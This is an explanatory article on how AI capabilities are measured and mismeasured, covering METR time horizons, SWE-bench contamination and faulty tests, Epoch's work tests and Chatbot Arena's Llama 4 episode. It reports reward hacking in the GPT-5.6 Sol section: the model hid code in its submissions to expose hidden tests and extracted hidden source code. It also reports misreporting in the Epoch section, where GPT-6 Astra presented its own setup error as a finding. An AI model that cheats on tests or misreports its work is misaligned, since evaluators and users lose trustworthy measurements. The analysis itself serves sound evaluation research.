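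METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the graph on 20 February 2026. Five days later, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a mood that had gone "from feverish to panicked" and reported that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling was in the length of the tasks. The METR author points out that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work one can automate, because the remaining failures are probably more complex and take people longer to fix.

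On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the calculation that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Two days later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) gave the horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but did not take the specific number literally.

The interval is so wide because the test had too few hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, but only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human 8 hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* also reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks above 8 hours at least some of the time. It always failed the other five, which are very little evidence about where its limit lies.

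By April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) had suggested that the graph "might be obsolete soon". On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put a notice on the page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. A reader who sees a point above 16 hours can conclude that the model did very well on METR's tasks, but can't tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 60.

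### GPT-5.6 Sol: three horizons from one test

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

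| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work.

The way a tester scores cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It cheats on five, and of the other five it solves three and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. If the tester drops the runs with cheating, it is 3 out of 5, or 60%. If cheating counts as success, it is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The first result puts the model's 50% time horizon below the length of these tasks, and the other two put it above.

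The longest tasks in METR's set take about 30 hours, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Once a model succeeds on more than half of those tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Both the 71-hour and 270-hour figures therefore come from extending the curve to lengths at which METR had no tasks.

Each way of scoring cheating runs also depends on an assumption about what the model could have done honestly. Counting a cheating run as a failure is accurate if the question is whether the model did the job, but it may understate ability, since a model can cheat on a task it could have solved. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out avoids bias only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, excluding those runs removes mostly failures, and this selection effect raises the score.

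The confidence interval does not account for the choice of how to score cheating. The range of 5 to 40 hours estimates how much the result would vary with other tasks of the same kind if METR always counted cheating as failure. It contains neither 71 nor 270 hours, and the interval for the second method starts at 13 hours, which excludes the 11.3. The scoring decision alone makes the highest estimate at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. On a graph where the horizon doubles every four months, that equals about a year and a half of progress.

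A journalist could attribute any of the three numbers to METR, but METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks. This judgement seems sensible, but because METR used the trend to interpret Sol's result, the result isn't independent evidence for the trend.

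A company that wants to hand over work to a model would do best to use the 11.3-hour estimate, which counts cheating as failure, because a model that cheats hasn't done the work. It should also check how often the model cheats, which no time horizon includes.

### Why equal multiples are not equal gains

On the graph's logarithmic vertical axis, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI.

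METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. In a simplified form, their curve is

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *α* − *β* *f*(log₂ *t*)

where *f* is a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. They estimated it from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. It rises almost in a straight line over most of the range, but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 25 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 3.

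On the flat stretch, a small improvement in a model makes its horizon much longer. A model that can barely manage 3-minute tasks is already close to managing 30-minute ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian find that the model with a 4-minute horizon and the one with a 15-minute horizon differed little in their chance of success at any task length.

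Their curves predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than METR's method did. The gain was clear only when they pooled all the models, because the intervals for most single models were too wide to show a difference. It came mainly from models from the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the finding changes the earlier points on the graph more than the latest ones.

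Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated an ability score for each model, without converting it into human time, and found that METR's published horizons follow this score almost perfectly after rescaling. The points on METR's graph may be a good measure of software ability in general, even where their values in minutes are misleading.

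METR could see the flat stretch only because it had many tasks of that length. Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, or a steep one, where each doubling would be much harder than the last.

### The trend is firmer than any single point

The claim that horizons double every few months has held up better than claims about how long a given model's horizon is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much the results depend on the times recorded for humans. METR treats each task's length as known exactly, although it may come from timing a few people or from an estimate. Including this uncertainty made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider.

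Other changes had larger effects. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But when a person gives up after five hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. Including the failures raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as people's times usually differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% across all these variations.

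Suppose METR's experts were slow, and every task really takes half as long as METR believes. Every horizon on the graph is then twice as long as it should be. A model shown at 2 hours belongs at 1, and a model released four months later and shown at 4 hours belongs at 2. The later model still has twice the horizon of the earlier one, so the doubling time is still four months. Because the graph's vertical axis is logarithmic, halving every horizon moves the whole line down without changing its slope.

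This protection fails if the error grows with task length. Suppose horizons appear to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, which is four doublings of four months each. If the one-hour tasks are correct but the 16-hour tasks really take 32 hours, there were five doublings of 3.2 months each. If the 16-hour tasks really take 8 hours, there were three doublings of 5.3 months each.

An error of this kind is plausible. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human completion times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler similarly suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to test this. The reanalysis shows that the doubling time is robust to the errors it examined, but whether this kind of error affects the results is still unresolved.

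### November 2026: longer tasks and weaker judgment

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

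METR's old set had too few long tasks to locate the best models' horizons. The new set has longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates, as Faisal notes, so the tasks' lengths are less certain. An error in the estimates would move the reported week up or down, and if the errors are worse for longer tasks, they would also change the 3.6 months.

The headline's "week's worth of human work" suggests everything an employee does in a week, which is usually dozens of short jobs, many of which require working with colleagues and knowing about earlier decisions. METR's tasks are single, self-contained projects. Its time horizons normally refer to the length of task that a model completes successfully half of the time, and the article doesn't mention this success rate.

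News reports also gave readers a confusing baseline for the new speed. Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both state that the original graph showed a doubling every four months. Coast FM reported seven months in February, and the METR author gives six to seven for the long-run trend. The four-month figure fits a more recent period. The METR author reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which works out to one doubling every 3.5 months. The new doubling time of 3.6 months is therefore no faster than the recent pace, but nearly twice as fast as the long-run trend.

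METR also added tasks that call for judgment, where no program can check the answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR calls Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". According to the summary line of Faisal's article, however, no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. METR has only a few judgment tasks, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The result supports the claim that models are weaker at these judgment tasks than at coding, but it can't show how fast the gap is closing.

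### Objections about realism, and METR's replies

The most common objection to the graph is that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work. METR scored its original tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real projects that tidy test problems lack. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the headline result should have been that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half.

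METR accepts most of the premise. It reports on its own page that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. (The section on SWE-bench Verified returns to this gap between passing tests and producing usable work.) The 30% figure is also old, because it describes the models in METR's original paper, the latest of which came out in February 2025. It is a fair criticism of how people read the first graph, but a poor guide to what models can do now.

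The METR author adds that the problem is hard to fix because AI companies train their models on the same kind of tasks that METR uses, ones that a computer can grade. The companies use such tasks because the grades determine what training reinforces. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would need to make its tasks more realistic than the ones the companies train on.

Since November 2026, critics have had data from inside the companies. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's graph, all at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal's summary gives the internal horizons as about 16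 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam's longer horizons are estimates converted into METR's hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They are not METR test results for those models. The gap in those multiples therefore reflects both the difference between tests and real work and any error in the conversion.

Another possible cause, which Naam discusses, is that nobody could complete some of the tasks. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such tasks. If 15% of the tasks employees assign are impossible as stated, a model must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. For the invented model at the start of this section, that would cut the 80% horizon from 48 minutes to about 10. This roughly fivefold cut is far less than 33-fold or 41-fold, so impossible tasks at that rate could explain only part of the gap. Even after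 a generous allowance for such problems, Naam's comparison is good evidence against reading METR's hours as the length of job one can hand to a model at work.

Critics also question whose times METR uses. METR's experts have about five years of relevant experience on average, and the METR author concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. METR's experts also start each task without background knowledge, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelance contractor two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time, and the model's horizon would be shorter if measured by that person's times. Counting the experts' failed attempts would make the horizons longer.

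METR replies that it had to make judgement calls about baselines, and that consistency matters more than the exact level. When it added random errors to the human times, the results barely changed. The longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even an error of several times is small compared with the range that determines the slope. That is a good defence of the trend, but it is little help to an executive who wants to know whether a model can do a particular four-hour job. For that, the METR author recommends measuring how long people take with an AI's help, including the time they spend writing instructions and checking the output. METR did something close to this in its trials with software developers, which a later section covers.

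### Extending the line

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will be today's horizon times 2 to the power *m*/*d*. Going from a 40-hour working week to a 167-hour working month takes about 2.1 doublings. The horizon would reach a working month in the summer of 2027 if each doubling took 3.6 months, or in early 2028 if each took seven. If today's true horizon were lower by the factor of 2.3 from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the summer 2027 date would be only about four months later. For distant dates, an error in the doubling time matters far more than an error in today's horizon, because it affects every further doubling.

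So far, simple extrapolation has tended to underestimate time horizons. METR's original paper extended the long-run trend to a horizon of one working month in 2030. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the same trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours to allow for a recent speed-up, and gave roughly a one-in-five chance that the figure would exceed 40. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The week-long tasks in the November update are about 40 hours long, though METR used a different task set for that measurement.

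This record provides little evidence about much longer horizons. The METR author notes that all the original tasks were self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works with no guidance at all. METR has no tasks that would distinguish the two, so the number would have no definite meaning.

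The shape of the curve is also uncertain. An AI that could do everything people can would have no upper limit to its horizon, so growth may become faster than exponential. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds such a speed-up into its model. According to the METR author, there is little data on the one parameter that controls the speed-up, and changing it can move the forecast arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

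## SWE-bench Verified: leaked answers, faulty tests and a wrong denominator

METR's time horizons are based largely on programming tasks that software can grade. So was the best-known score in AI coding, the percentage of problems a model solves on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, but in February 2026 it advised other developers to stop reporting the scores because answers had leaked into training data and many of the tests were faulty. One news report on that advice made the faults look more than three times as common as OpenAI had found.

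### From a bug report to a score

Each problem comes from a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Someone reported a bug or requested a feature, and a programmer later changed the code to address it. The model gets the text of that report or request and the project's code from before the change, and has to write its own change, called a patch.

Tests from the project then grade the patch, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the patch fixes the problem. Others already passed and should still pass, to check that the patch broke nothing else. The model never sees the tests, and its patch must pass all of them.

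The original SWE-bench of 2023 had 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects. Some had vague descriptions, and some had tests that rejected correct patches. OpenAI therefore asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers judging each one independently, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of those 500 need a change of only one or two lines.

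The score soon became a regular part of product launches. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published it beside their other headline numbers, and that the trade press treated it as proof that a model was ready for business use. Ganhotra also cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

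### 138 problems or 500

By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

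The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required a detail the description never mentioned. One set of tests, for example, requires a function called `get_annotation`, so a programmer who fixed the problem without writing a function of that name would fail. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for work that nobody had asked for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. The other seven had assorted faults.

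OpenAI wrote "at least 59.4% of the audited problems" in its summary. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported this as "at least 59.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks", which changes the denominator from the 138 audited problems to all 500 in the benchmark.

| Reading | Faulty problems | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's finding | 82 | 138 audited | 59.4% |
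| The same 82 as a share of the benchmark | 82 | 500 | 16.4% |
| The Decoder's version | 297 | 500 | 59.4% |

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems because of a selection effect. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because o3 had trouble with them, and a test that rejects correct patches can cause that trouble. Problems that o3 solved repeatedly are much less likely to have such a test.

The 362 unaudited problems may still have other faults. If a test is too lenient, a model can pass with an incomplete patch, and an audit of failures will not find that test. The 16.4% is therefore a minimum. If 5% of the unaudited problems were faulty, the total would be about 100, or 20% of the benchmark. The Decoder's figure would be correct only if 215 of the 362 were faulty.

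A reader could have caught this mistake without opening OpenAI's post. If 297 of the 500 problems rejected correct solutions, a model without leaked answers could hardly score above 41%, but the best models were scoring about 80%. With 82 such problems, the ceiling is about 84%, which fits the slowdown that prompted the audit.

The correct figure is still bad for the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the problems, or 25 to 50 of them, were flawed. That estimate was too low, unless the two organisations define a flaw quite differently.

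### Leaked answers raise a score and strict tests lower it

OpenAI's other complaint was contamination. The projects behind SWE-bench are public, and so are the original fixes, so both can end up in the text on which companies train their models. (This differs from the cheating in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, where the model went looking for answers during the test.)

OpenAI first noticed signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added a setting of that name at around version 4.1, after the version of the code it was supposed to be fixing.

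If leaks explain all 31 of those passes, they added 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score. But the faulty tests lowered the score, so readers can't tell from the published percentage whether it is too high or too low.

Suppose a model can properly fix 70% of the problems in a benchmark of 500. The tests are fair for 400 problems, and the model passes 280 of them. The tests for the other 100 require some detail that the problem doesn't state, so the 70 good patches the model writes there all fail. The table shows how the results change when the model has memorized more of the original fixes.

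| Extra passes from memory, faulty problems | Extra passes from memory, fair problems | Total passes | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 280 | 56% | 14 points too low |
| 20 | 10 | 310 | 62% | 8 points too low |
| 40 | 30 | 350 | 70% | None |
| 70 | 60 | 410 | 82% | 12 points too high |

In the third row, the two errors happen to cancel out, so the score is exactly right. The table also shows why comparisons between models are unreliable. All models face the same strict tests, but each company trains on different data, so two equally able models could score 62% and 82%.

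The problem gets worse near the top of the scale, because once a model passes nearly all the fair problems, most of the remaining points are on faulty ones, where remembering the original fix helps most. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. That is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how many points any model gained from leaks. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may also have a strategic interest in this conclusion, since a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals look better than they are.

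### How researchers look for contamination

The most direct test for leaked answers is to ask a model to recite them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 could see the original fix and had up to 15 turns to vary its approach. A second model judged how much the answers revealed, and OpenAI also checked for cases in which GPT-5 had itself revealed too much. All three models reproduced original fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some problems.

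OpenAI's published examples vary in how strongly they suggest leaked answers. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the substance of the description, the corrected line of code and its line number. It is hard to see how it could have guessed these details. GPT-5.2 got a hint about a missing username and wrote a condition that also covered a missing password. The original fix does too, but a careful programmer might have added that check anyway.

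Opus 4.5 recited lines that the fix had deleted. Those lines were in the old code, which a model sees when it attempts the problem, so this example is better evidence of memorised code than of a memorised answer.

Checking whether a model can recite a fix can miss contamination, because the model may have learned something useful from the fix without being able to repeat it. The check can also overstate the effect of contamination, since a model that can recite a fix might have solved the problem without having seen it.

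Another approach is to compare scores on questions that closely resemble the training data with scores on questions that don't. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did this for two older coding benchmarks and found gaps of 32% to 62.5%. This requires access to the training data, which most leading companies keep secret. Leaked answers also may not explain the whole gap, because questions that resemble a lot of existing code tend to be routine and therefore easier.

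Researchers can also check whether a model does worse on problems published after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, allows this because it records when each problem appeared. Suppose a model scores 60% on the older problems and 45% on the newer ones. The newer ones may be harder. If a second model, whose training data includes both groups, drops by 10 points, only about 5 points of the first model's 15-point drop look like contamination. With 100 problems in each group, the margin of error on the 15-point drop is about 14 points, so the comparison couldn't detect small leaks. The method can't work within SWE-bench Verified, because its problems all date from 2023 or earlier and could all be in current models' training data.

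Fresh or private questions avoid the leak, but outsiders can't inspect them. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contains or how anyone vetted it. A lower score on private questions is also ambiguous, because the questions may be harder as well as unseen.

### Why 70% became 23%

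SWE-Bench Pro, which the company Scale AI built to replace SWE-bench Verified, shows how large that ambiguity can be. Of its 1,865 problems, 731 are public, 858 are kept secret to check later whether models have become too well adapted to the public ones, and 276 come from the private code of start-ups. Deng and colleagues took the first two groups from public projects with "copyleft" licences, which allow commercial use but require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same licence. They expected this legal obstacle to deter AI companies from training on the code.

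In September 2025 GPT-5 scored 23.3% on the public problems in Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7%. Both had scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI presents these lower scores as "a more accurate measure of an agent's true problem-solving capabilities". Memorised answers do not necessarily explain the whole gap of roughly 47 points.

However, the problems in SWE-Bench Pro are much bigger. Deng and colleagues left out any that needed ten or fewer changed lines, and the average solution changes 107 lines in four files. A third of the problems in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines. SWE-Bench Pro also covers programming languages besides Python, and models did worse in some of them.

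The settings matter too. A later version of the same paper, from November 2025, reports several results on the same 731 public problems:

| Model | Issue text only, $2 cost limit | Full instructions, $2 cost limit | Full instructions, main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 8.4% | 25.9% | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 8.2% | 22.7% | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not given | 17.6% | 42.7% |

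Deng and colleagues describe only one difference in settings between the last two columns, the cost limit. Without it, Sonnet 4's score more than doubled. Under the limit, more than half of its failed runs ended before it submitted a patch. Many of those failures therefore show only that the run stopped too early.

The "full instructions" are requirements that people at Scale AI wrote for each problem, including the names that the tests expect. When the researchers removed them, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, which they attribute to tests rejecting valid solutions. GPT-5's scores on the same problems therefore ranged from 8% to 42%, and leaked answers explain none of that range.

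Models scored even lower on the private start-up code. In the September results, GPT-5 fell from 23.3% on the public problems to 14.9% on the private ones, and Sonnet 4 fell from 17.6% to 9.1%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to more complex code. Leaks of the public problems could also explain some of it, and it's impossible to tell from the scores how much each contributed.

To measure contamination alone, a tester would need to run a model with the same settings on two equally hard sets of problems, one leaked and one not. Comparing results on the public set and the 858 secret problems could come close to this, since Deng and colleagues built the secret problems to mirror the public ones.

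### From 23% to 80%, and a second audit

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a recommendation that lasted five months. OpenAI's own tests had found some contamination in that benchmark too, but less often than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

Scores on the public problems had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The first score was GPT-5's, and Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* attributes the second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Part of the 57-point rise came from a better test set-up, because GPT-5 itself reached 41.8% within two months with a higher reasoning setting and no $2 limit. That leaves more than 38 points for better models, further set-up improvements and leaks.

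In July 2026 OpenAI published its audit of the 731 public problems. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and OpenAI put those through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each problem and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers examined each problem and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

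This time OpenAI's percentages refer to the whole public set. Dividing the engineers' count by only the 286 suspicious problems would give 87%, and a reader could then repeat The Decoder's mistake by calling 87% of the benchmark broken. The other 445 problems got no close review, so the 34.1% figure counts them all as sound.

The audit found some familiar faults, such as strict tests and descriptions that left out requirements, as well as descriptions that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. It also found tests that checked too little. Unlike strict tests, these push scores up, because an incomplete patch can pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 problems, while the agents' review found it in only 4.1%.

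Fable 5's top score of 80.3% means it passed 587 problems. If the engineers were right that 249 problems are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken problems. By the agents' count, the minimum is 56. Some of these passes may be good work, since a complete patch also passes a lenient test. Others may come from incomplete patches, lucky guesses about unstated details, or memory. OpenAI hasn't published its verdict on each problem, as Ganhotra points out, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the score on the sound ones.

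Companies sometimes attach warnings to their scores. Ganhotra found an asterisk beside GPT-5.5's score on SWE-Bench Pro, with a note about evidence of memorisation, and a footnote in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, where the company wrote that its checks had flagged some problems as possibly memorised. People rarely include such notes when they copy a score into a headline or a sales presentation.

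Benchmarks outside coding also have faulty answer keys. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a benchmark question whose correct answer was "$5" and whose grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". In another case, correcting a benchmark's faults moved the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 from third-last to second place. The Stanford researchers look for questions that unusually many models get wrong, have a language model examine them, and pass the suspicious ones to people. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions they flagged were flawed.

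That 84% is a share of the flagged questions. It doesn't show what share of all questions is flawed, or how many flawed ones the method missed. Because the search starts from wrong answers, it will tend to miss questions that are too easy to pass, as OpenAI's first audit did.

### What a passing patch is worth

Even if every leaked answer were removed and every test repaired, the score would measure only how often a model's patches pass fair tests. Software maintainers also want code that others can read, follows the project's conventions and causes no problems elsewhere. Whether SWE-bench Verified measures useful programming is a question of construct validity.

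METR recruited four maintainers, the programmers who approve changes to a project, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem.

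Maintainers also disagree with each other, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Before this adjustment, the models' scores were 35 percentage points lower with maintainers as judges than with automatic tests. After it, they were still 24 points lower.

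The gap's existence is more certain than its size. With 47 human patches, the Wilson interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so the example model's adjusted score could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's margins of error omit this uncertainty and treat patches for the same problem as independent, although the study covered only 95 problems. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points in one to 43 in another.

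The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the rejected patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the "roughly half" figure may not hold for late-2026 models.

Epoch AI has also tested those newer models on tasks based on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 such tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

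The 65% is a share of the criteria, not of the tasks, so it doesn't measure how much of the work AI can take over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a task is ready to hand over only when the result meets 100% of the criteria, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results from a person. The criteria that the models met may also have been the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those blank answers as an important finding about the models' abilities.

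In November, Epoch repeated the test with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of general capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard. The result comes from one small organisation and depends on the choice of tasks. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once a model can do them, models will keep failing the test even as they take over more of the work.

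## Chatbot Arena: how picking the best of many tries raises a score

Anyone with a web browser can judge AI models on Chatbot Arena, whereas METR's software maintainers and Epoch AI's staff judged AI work in their own fields. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Researchers from several universities, including UC Berkeley, launched the site in May 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. In about two years, visitors tested more than 400 public models and about 300 others before their release, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*.

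AI companies quote their Arena ratings when they launch models. In April 2025 it emerged that some had tested many versions in private, while the public saw a score only for the version they released. Choosing the best of many tries raises a score, but luck adds far less than the 100 points in the best-known claim about this effect.

### From votes to ratings

The simplest score would be the share of votes a model wins, but a model that mostly met weak opponents would then look too good. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that is also common in sport. It gives each competitor a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If *D* is model A's rating minus model B's, then

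chance that A wins = 1 / ( 1 + 10^(−*D*/400) )

Software searches for the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most likely.

| Lead in rating points | Share of votes the leader should win |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 11 | 51.6% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

The better model wins about 52 of 100 votes when it leads by 11 points, a difference a casual user would not notice, and about 64 when it leads by 100 points.

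Only the differences between ratings matter. Adding 200 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1417 doesn't measure how often a model's answers are correct. Visitors can also pick a winner when both answers are wrong.

A rating also depends on which questions visitors ask. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the main critique of the site, Singh, Nan and colleagues point out that it limited questions to 12,000 characters, about 2,000 words. They also cite a released set of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A law firm that wants a model to review long contracts learns little from visitors' votes. The votes do carry information about quality, since the site's founders reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they largely agreed with experts' votes.

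### Llama 4: second place and 32nd place

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some early coverage, such as Beebom's *Meta Releases Llama 4 AI Models*, credited the 1417 to Llama 4 Maverick itself rather than to the experimental version. Researchers then noticed the fine print, and The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that Meta had optimised the experimental version "for conversationality". Meta replied that it experiments with all types of custom variants. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer, although The Verge found no explicit rule against what Meta had done.

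LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. LMArena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April.

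A developer who downloaded Maverick because it was "second in the Arena" therefore got a model that ranked 30 places lower. They could not have learned this from a confidence interval, because the score was an accurate measurement of a different version of Maverick.

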